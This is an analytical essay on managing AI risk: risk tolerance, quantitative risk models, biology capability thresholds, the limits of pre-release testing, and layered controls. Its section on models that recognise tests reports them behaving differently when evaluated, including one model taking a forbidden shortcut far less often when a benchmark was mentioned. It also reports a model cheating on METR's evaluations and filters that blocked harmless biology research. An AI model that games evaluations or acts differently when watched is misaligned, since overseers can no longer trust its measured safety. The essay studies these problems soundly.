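When losses are rare and extreme, a period without one is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year if the chance of an attack is 1% a year, and 10 if the chance is 0.1%. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second, so a decade without one hardly helps in choosing between the two estimates, even though they differ tenfold.

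Experts could fill the gap, but they disagree, and few know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for such wide ranges, is 1 in 1,000, so the company's choice of averaging method changes the estimate by a factor of five.

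*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk, where likelihood and severity can be estimated, from uncertainty, where at least one of them cannot. The paper notes that we may know an AI system can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how much more often attacks will happen across an economy. It argues that governments should put more effort into limiting damage from whatever happens and less into predicting it. That is sound advice for a government, but a developer about to release a model still has to decide how strong its controls should be, and any decision will imply some estimate of likelihood and severity.

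### Building a quantitative risk model

A quantitative risk model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones that people can inspect separately. The approach comes from nuclear engineering, where a 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator split reactor accidents into smaller events and combined their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues summarise a version for AI that Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025. In outline, the modellers do the following:

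1. They choose a scenario by specifying who attacks, what the target is and which method they use.
2. They divide the attack into steps. From past data, they estimate how often such attacks begin without help from AI, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its scores on a standard test, and ask experts how a given score would change each of these numbers.
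4. They turn the experts' answers into ranges, with some values more probable than others.
5. A computer draws one value from each range and works out the year's damage. It repeats this many times, which gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In a companion study, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, dividing them into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They looked at four ways AI could add to the damage: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each step and greater harm per attack. They used two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some scenarios by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them work faster or allowing less skilled people to take part.

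The invented figures below show how such a model works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of reaching valuable data | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of copying the data undetected | 20% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$20 million** | **$65 million** |

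The expected damage more than triples because the increases multiply, even though no single figure rises by more than half. A company can also use the model to estimate what a control is worth. If better monitoring brought the chance of copying data undetected back down to 20%, the expected damage would fall from $65 million to $43 million, and the company could compare that $22 million reduction with the cost of the monitoring.

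Jackson and colleagues list many unsolved problems. One is that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that writes good malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think it equally likely that an AI system is strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%, so a modeller who assumes independence would calculate a 12.5% chance of completing the attack (0.5³). The correct figure is about 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. Modelling such links takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be linked grows quickly, from 10 in a model with 5 quantities to 45 in a model with 10.

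Another problem is that a model covers only the scenarios its builders chose. If they modelled five kinds of attack and criminals have twenty, the total will be too low. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still help a company decide which of two controls to buy, but it is much less useful for showing that a product is safe, which requires an upper bound.

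Validation may be the hardest problem. Researchers normally test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as checking whether the result changes greatly when one uncertain input changes, though a model can pass that check and still be wrong.

Some researchers use AI models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues call this promising but circular, since the models supplying the estimates resemble the systems being assessed. They also found no agreement on how best to structure a risk model. Several of them helped develop the methods they criticise, which makes their concessions more persuasive.

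They still defend modelling, partly because building a model forces people to state their assumptions. Two teams might disagree about whether the annual damage is $20 million or $200 million but agree on which control would reduce it most. That agreement is enough for many decisions, but not for deciding whether the damage is acceptable.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Legal scholars such as Margot Kaminski object that some harms do not fit this kind of calculation at all. If software rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she loses a job, which can be given a price, but she also suffers an insult to her dignity and a violation of her right to equal treatment. Risk assessments tend to leave these harms out or give them an arbitrary number. They also add up harms across a population, even though each person has their own right to equal treatment. If a new version of the software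 wrongly rejects 20 people instead of 100, the total harm is lower, but each of the 20 still has grounds for complaint.

Jackson and colleagues exclude algorithmic bias and job losses from their paper and concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but a company that did the same would spend its money on the harms that are easiest to count. According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, even with a matrix it is difficult to compare the level of risk between different categories of consequence, such as an injury and a damaged reputation.

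Defenders of measurement can reply that refusing to quantify harms has often been worse for the people whose rights are at stake. An employer that compares rejection rates between ethnic groups may discover discrimination that no single applicant could have proved. Managers also often ignore harms that have no number attached when they divide up the budget.

The reply works for detecting violations, but not for deciding how many to permit. A law can instead ban some uses outright, whatever their expected benefits, as the EU AI Act does with practices it classes as an unacceptable risk. Engineers have proposed something similar. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and others argue for firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events, and probabilities for everything else. For the hiring tool, the employer could forbid any use of ethnicity, give every rejected applicant a right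 to a human review, and apply a numerical tolerance only to ordinary errors. The calculation cannot determine which harms belong in which group, so someone would still have to decide.

### How companies and laws set the tolerance

A complete risk tolerance includes both the severity of an outcome and its maximum acceptable probability. For example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its models contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people.

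Existing rules rarely set a complete risk tolerance. NIST leaves the tolerance for others to set. The EU AI Act is stricter and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure and leaves the initial judgement to the provider. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB-53 defines catastrophic risk as covering events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the severity but not the probability that a developer may accept.

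All twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no condition that an outsider could check. The companies also had least to learn from each other about analysing and evaluating risks. A company that adopted all of their best practices would score only 28% in that area, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still in development.

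Developers should state how much risk they will tolerate, even though nobody can measure whether a model's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and a precise estimate would be false precision. A developer that chooses its controls has already accepted whatever risk remains, and Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily scrutinise that risk if the figure is unstated. A written tolerance also shows when a company lowers its standards. Several developers assess risk relative to what competitors have released, so if each firm accepts slightly more than the last, the risk accepted across the industry can rise without any firm breaking a promise.

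Most developers use capability thresholds as a substitute for estimating how likely a disaster is, because they can test only what a model can do. But capability is only one part of risk. The danger from a model that can help make a weapon also depends on how many people would try to make one, what else they would need and who might stop them.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic has made and published more of these decisions than most developers. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter controls, called AI Safety Level 3. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's tests included measuring how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic applied the controls because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help Level 3 was meant to guard against,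 though it had not established that the model was dangerous.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe, and simple arithmetic can justify it. If controls would prevent a harm that costs 1,000 times as much as they do, they are worth having whenever the chance of that harm without them exceeds 1 in 1,000. An inconclusive test seldom lowers the estimated chance below that level.

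Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds the company was by then using for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace rare expert talent. Anthropic regards the need for such talent as the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has stronger controls, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

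Anthropic has judged each of its recent top models to be above CB-1 and below CB-2, with varying confidence. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The decision on Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limited a model's ability to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic still applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 at release as it did to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

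Comparing each model with the previous one is efficient, but it can hide a large total change. If every release is 15% more capable than the one before, then five releases later the model is twice as capable. The comparison is safe only if the company also keeps measuring how far its models are from a fixed threshold.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that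 were only superficially relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were.

The time saved nearly doubled in two months, but the plans remained poor. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the line, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. He is also not convinced that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance. The main weakness of the decision is that no score was fixed beforehand, so Anthropic has to weigh the evidence after seeing it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has applied the same standard each time.

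MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concludes that the determination for the previous model depended mostly on that model's failures of strategic judgement, expert-level thinking and technical guidance in exercises with human participants. These failures are real evidence, but they are hard to express as a number, and a better-organised team might work around them.

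Anthropic has also updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that could greatly help a competent team without being able to replace the world's best specialists would meet only the old wording.

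Anthropic can answer that the label matters less than the controls, which it has strengthened without waiting for a model to reach CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also observes that companies take many of their real decisions before a model clearly crosses a line, but argues that they should therefore define intermediate warning levels, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. These levels would make the gradual build-up visible and leave less to the judgement of senior leaders.

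Strict controls can also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had stopped a lot of harmless work. Starting cautiously may still have been right, because Anthropic could lift a block within weeks but could not undo help it had given someone to build a weapon.

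### Who should decide what is acceptable

In all these cases the developer both estimated the risk and decided whether to accept it. There are practical reasons for this, since the developer knows the model best and can act within days, while a legislature may need years. Anthropic takes advice from external testers but makes the decision itself.

The developer receives the profit from a release, while outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company $100 million but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $50 billion. The expected cost to the public is $500 million, five times the profit. A company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. If it considers only its own profit and loss, it will go ahead even if its estimate of the risk is correct.

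Risks that seem small to each company also add up. If twelve developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces about a 1.2% chance of at least one catastrophe each year and 11% over a decade. No developer has chosen that total or can limit it alone.

One solution is for developers and independent experts to estimate the risk, and for a body accountable to the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Knowing how a model works helps an engineer estimate its risk, but gives no special authority to decide how many strangers may be put at risk. The people who could be harmed would also have some say through their representatives, which they do not have when a company sets the limit in its internal policy.

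Lawmakers may be reluctant to set a numerical limit on risk, because a politician who names an acceptable number of deaths is likely to be criticised for it at the next election. That may be why laws use words such as "acceptable" instead. A public limit would achieve little if the developer alone estimated the risk, since the company could meet any limit by assuming that few people would attempt an attack. Outsiders would need enough access to check the assumptions, and Jackson and colleagues still consider it an unsolved question who should build and validate risk models.

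A government that cannot yet justify a numerical limit on risk could begin by requiring each developer to state its tolerance in its own words, specify before running a test which result would change its decision, and publish its reasons when it moves a threshold. These requirements don't depend on a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. They would let outsiders see how much risk a company has accepted on their behalf and object before the release.

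## What tests before release can and cannot show

Developers use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, to help rate many risks. One evaluation might check whether a model can write working malicious code, and another might count how often it hides a mistake from its user. Testers observe one version of the system, with particular tools and instructions, on a limited set of tasks. But developers want to draw a much broader conclusion, such as that the system will rarely cause harm when millions of people use it.

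Suppose the employer tries its hiring tool on 1,000 old applications and finds no wrongful rejections. To conclude that the tool is fair, the employer has to assume that 1,000 applications are enough to reveal a rare fault, and that its staff looked for weaknesses as hard as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV would. It also has to assume that matching past recruiters' decisions is the same as being fair, and that next year's applicants will resemble the old ones. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the test result is correct.

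### How much a run of clean trials proves

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run allows the testers to reject high values of p. By the usual 95% standard, they can reject any rate that would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

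(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day.

Three failures per 1,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, since a system that never fails would also pass all 1,000 trials. But the testers would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day. A single failure in the original 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 4.7 per 1,000.

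The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each. If they have 50 scenarios with 20 variants of each, and the variants of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 trials provide only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 6%.

The trials must also resemble real use. Testers can choose unusually difficult cases, where failures are more common, and finding no failures in those is more reassuring than finding none in ordinary cases. But testers cannot convert the result into failures per day unless they know how often such cases occur in practice.

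A small sample is the easiest limitation to fix when a computer can run and mark the trials, but this is much harder when each trial needs a person, a laboratory and several weeks.

### Why a poor score does not prove inability

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task. If it fails, the testers may not have asked in the right way, given it the right tools or tried often enough. A test of ability therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, testers who give a model one attempt at a task it completes 10% of the time will usually see it fail. With 20 attempts, they have an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A criminal who can check the results can keep trying until an attempt works.

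*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met only about 41% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed, but a tester who saw only the first scores could have concluded that they lacked it.

People can also get less help from a model than it is able to give. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A study of assisted novices can therefore understate how much the same models would help someone more skilled at using them.

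Abilities can also appear to grow after release without any change to the model. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that people may need months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful (METR, 2026). A company that tests a model for two weeks has to guess the effect of those later improvements.

A score can also be too high, because a model may have memorised the answers or exploited a flaw in the marking. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, quotes METR as declining to treat any of its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a "robust measurement" of the model's abilities, after cheating made the results hard to interpret. A score therefore sets a lower bound on a model's abilities only for tasks the model really completed, and testers have to read its work as well as its score.

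### From answering questions to working in a laboratory

Most tests measure a proxy, something easier to observe than the harm itself. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people start an epidemic, so developers ask it questions about biology instead.

By early 2025, models were doing very well on these questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. But the test involves no hands-on laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a text-only part of the same test for a newer model, states that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

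A proxy like this used to be more informative. A model that knew much less than a virologist was unlikely to replace one, so a company could use a low score to help rule out the danger. A high score does not show that the danger is real, because a person also needs materials, practical skill and time. As METR points out, models now beat experts on most such benchmarks, so developers can no longer rule out a risk with benchmarks alone.

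*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

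The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants worked without a teacher or written protocols and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

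| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

A P value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The trial gave no sign that AI helped participants complete all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

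However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

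The AI group also got further before giving up or running out of time, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The evidence best fits a modest benefit, but there could be no benefit or a fairly large one.

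The choice of proxy matters. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and tested the novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Their study was smaller, with 57 participants, but its confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. A company that had run only the computer tasks would have reached a much more alarming conclusion than one that had run only the laboratory trial.

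### Why the novices failed and what newer models change

Many people attribute results like these to tacit knowledge, the practical skill a person learns by doing. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If practical skill were the only obstacle, better models would make little difference as long as they could only describe what to do.

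A later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people in the AI group succeeded.

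Counting only the 29 people who chose correctly raises the apparent success rate for the practical part of the task from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The second figure may overstate how well the others could have done, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the comparison shows that a large share of the failures happened before practical skill became decisive, at a point where good advice could have helped.

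Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. The trial's results describe models from mid-2025, so they are a poor basis for reassurance about current ones. Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against treating inexperience as a security measure in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

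Other studies reach different results, partly because they measure different things. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Writing a feasible protocol is closer to the real harm than answering a question, but it is only one stage of recreating a virus.

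In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked people with limited scientific training to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, one never used it, and one planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four areas, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. A developer that looked only at the quality of the instructions would have reported a problem in all four areas.

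Even a perfect laboratory trial would not show how much harm a gain in skill would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a study connected with the 2025 trial, in which forecasters considered a much larger effect than that trial found. They associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a repeated trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is an opinion, not a measurement, but it takes into account that most people who could make a virus would never try to release one.

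### A hospital model that did worse elsewhere

A test can measure the right outcome and still mislead if the system later operates in a different place. A well-known example is a model that Epic, an American supplier of patient-record software, offered to hospitals. It repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

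*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The area under its ROC curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis.

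Some of this could happen even if the original test was sound. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the illness is as well as on the model. In the Michigan data, the model flagged 33% of patients who developed sepsis and raised no alert for 83% of those who didn't. If it performed equally well in a hospital where 2% of patients developed sepsis, compared with about 7% in Michigan, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Hospitals also differ in how they record symptoms, when they order tests and how they define sepsis.

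Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about how to use the product, but it implies that the developer's accuracy figure does not automatically apply to a new hospital. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 result therefore does not show how well the current version performs.

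The dependence on doctors' orders mattered because a model can seem to predict an illness that a doctor has already noticed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the Epic model's accuracy fell to about chance on predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. A test that included later predictions would have credited the model with information it had, in effect, received from the doctors.

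NIST's *Measure*, another chapter of its online handbook, advises organisations to check whether measurements from one context apply in another, and to compare a system's performance before and after deployment. These checks are harder for a general-purpose chatbot than for a sepsis model, because the chatbot's developer cannot list all the settings in which people will use it.

### Models that recognise a test

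Developers' 2026 system cards, the reports they publish with new models, describe models that often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. This makes behaviour in use harder to predict, because tests may show only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being checked. Running more tests does not solve this problem. If a model misbehaved in 2% of real situations but never in one it recognised as a test, a million recognisable tests would reveal no misbehaviour.

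The effect can also be to make a model look less safe. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

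A quick experiment on another model produced a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The findings, which peralice calls very tentative, come from one artificial task. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation.

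It would help to know how much, and in which direction, recognising a test changes each model's behaviour. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports how often Claude Mythos 5.2 appears to recognise a test, but gives little indication of how much this changes its behaviour. A reader of the system card therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the safety results upwards or downwards, or by how much.

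### Ways to narrow the gaps

Companies can also release a system in stages. This mainly addresses sample size, because the first users supply far more trials than a test team can, and it partly addresses the setting. If the new system handles 1% of an eventual million daily uses for 30 days, the company gets 300,000 trials. A month without failures would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, or 10 failures a day after full release.

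That calculation assumes that the company notices every failure. If it would notice only one in ten, there could be ten times as many failures, or as many as 100 a day, in a month with no observed failures. The first users may also differ from later ones. As the GPT-4o update showed, good reactions from an early group do not help much if the company is measuring the wrong thing.

Monitoring after release covers what a system does in ordinary use, so it helps when the setting differs from the test or the model recognises tests. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI is starting to track the difference between tests and real use directly. A hospital can begin before doctors use a sepsis model, by running it in the background without showing them its scores and comparing those scores with what happens to the patients. Monitoring depends on learning the outcome. A hospital eventually finds out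 which patients had sepsis, but an AI developer rarely finds out what a user did with an answer about virology.

Outside replication can reveal a lack of effort, because new testers may try methods the developer's staff did not think of. It can also reveal problems with the setting, as it did in Michigan. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, SecureBio tested it with knowledge questions and multi-step tasks, and its scientists manually assessed a version without the usual safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. How much outsiders can find depends on the access the company gives them. If they repeat the same questions in the same way, they will confirm the score but also reproduce any weakness in the proxy.

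A better proxy usually takes more time. METR estimates that the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is between its estimates for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). But a team of four needed more than a year to complete the trial, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that companies apply to each model. Such a check would have been useful in 2025, when the benchmarks alone suggested a larger benefit to novices than the laboratory results did.

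The proposal works only if a company can strengthen its controls after a release. METR acknowledges that the proposal does not suit models that a developer cannot withdraw, or dangers too great to tolerate until the next trial. Those cases need a safety margin, which means adding controls before a test shows that the model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies did this in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's first release under its Level 3 controls was one example.

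A safety margin helps mainly when testers have made too little effort or used imperfect proxies, because it leaves room for users to get more out of the model than the testers did. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of a set of tasks, and expects that better tools could raise a model's score by half. It should then strengthen its controls at 40%. That figure is only as reliable as the two estimates behind it. But METR notes that effective controls take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show the danger may not have them ready.

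## Whether the controls are strong enough

A control is adequate if it brings the residual risk within the risk tolerance. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 people each year, and the recruiter who rereads applications with career gaps catches 80 of these errors. The remaining 20 are within the tolerance if the employer accepts 30 wrongful rejections a year, but not if it accepts only 10.

Controls can prevent a harm, detect it or limit the damage. The employer could prevent some wrongful rejections by retraining the software to ignore career gaps. The second reading and the monthly comparison of rejection rates detect them, and a right of appeal limits the damage for applicants who are still wrongly rejected. A developer of AI models might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that flags suspicious conversations, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

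Detection reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous incidents and staff respond in time to half of its alerts, the company stops 45% of the incidents. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 50%, while responding in time to every alert from the existing monitor would raise it to 90%.

### Good design and working controls

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 2201*, its standard on financial controls, tells auditors to test a control's design and operation separately. The design is effective if the control would do its job when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. The operation is effective if the people who carry out the control do so as prescribed and have that competence and authority.

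If the employer's limit is 30 wrongful rejections a year, the second reading is adequately designed, since the recruiter would catch 80 of the 100 and leave 20. But if she is busy and opens only three quarters of the files, she catches 60, and 40 people are wrongly rejected. The control would also fail in operation if she could only recommend changes and her manager usually ignored them.

The PCAOB ranks evidence that a control works from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. The employer could ask the recruiter whether she rereads the files, but it would learn more from the log of files she opened, and most from a colleague who rereads a sample without seeing her decisions. By this standard, a developer's statement that it monitors its models is weak evidence that the monitoring works.

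Under the standard, a control can count as effective despite some lapses. That is reasonable for a company's accounts, which it can correct later, but harder to accept for a control against irreversible harm.

### Layers that fail together

Few controls catch everything, so organisations use several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advises developers to use independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. Engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others.

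Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss a request in 0.1³ of cases, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have one shared cause, which defeats all three layers at once. The combined miss rate is then

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.0205.

The first term is the 2% of requests that get past all three layers for the shared reason, and the second is the 0.05% that get past them by coincidence. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, about 205 succeed instead of 10.

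A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, since about 200 requests would still get through. Cutting the shared part of the failures from a fifth to a tenth would reduce that number to about 107. The three layers are still worth having, because a single layer would let 1,000 through.

This kind of joint breakdown is a common-cause failure. In AI, several things can produce one:

- The same base model. A developer may build a chatbot and the filter that checks it from one model, so a disguised request that fools the chatbot may also fool the filter.
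- The same training data. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same errors.
- The same staff. If one team designs a filter, tests it and investigates its alerts, a danger the team has not thought of can get past all three steps.
- The same untested assumption. Several controls may depend on the belief that a model under test cannot reach the internet, and nobody may have checked.

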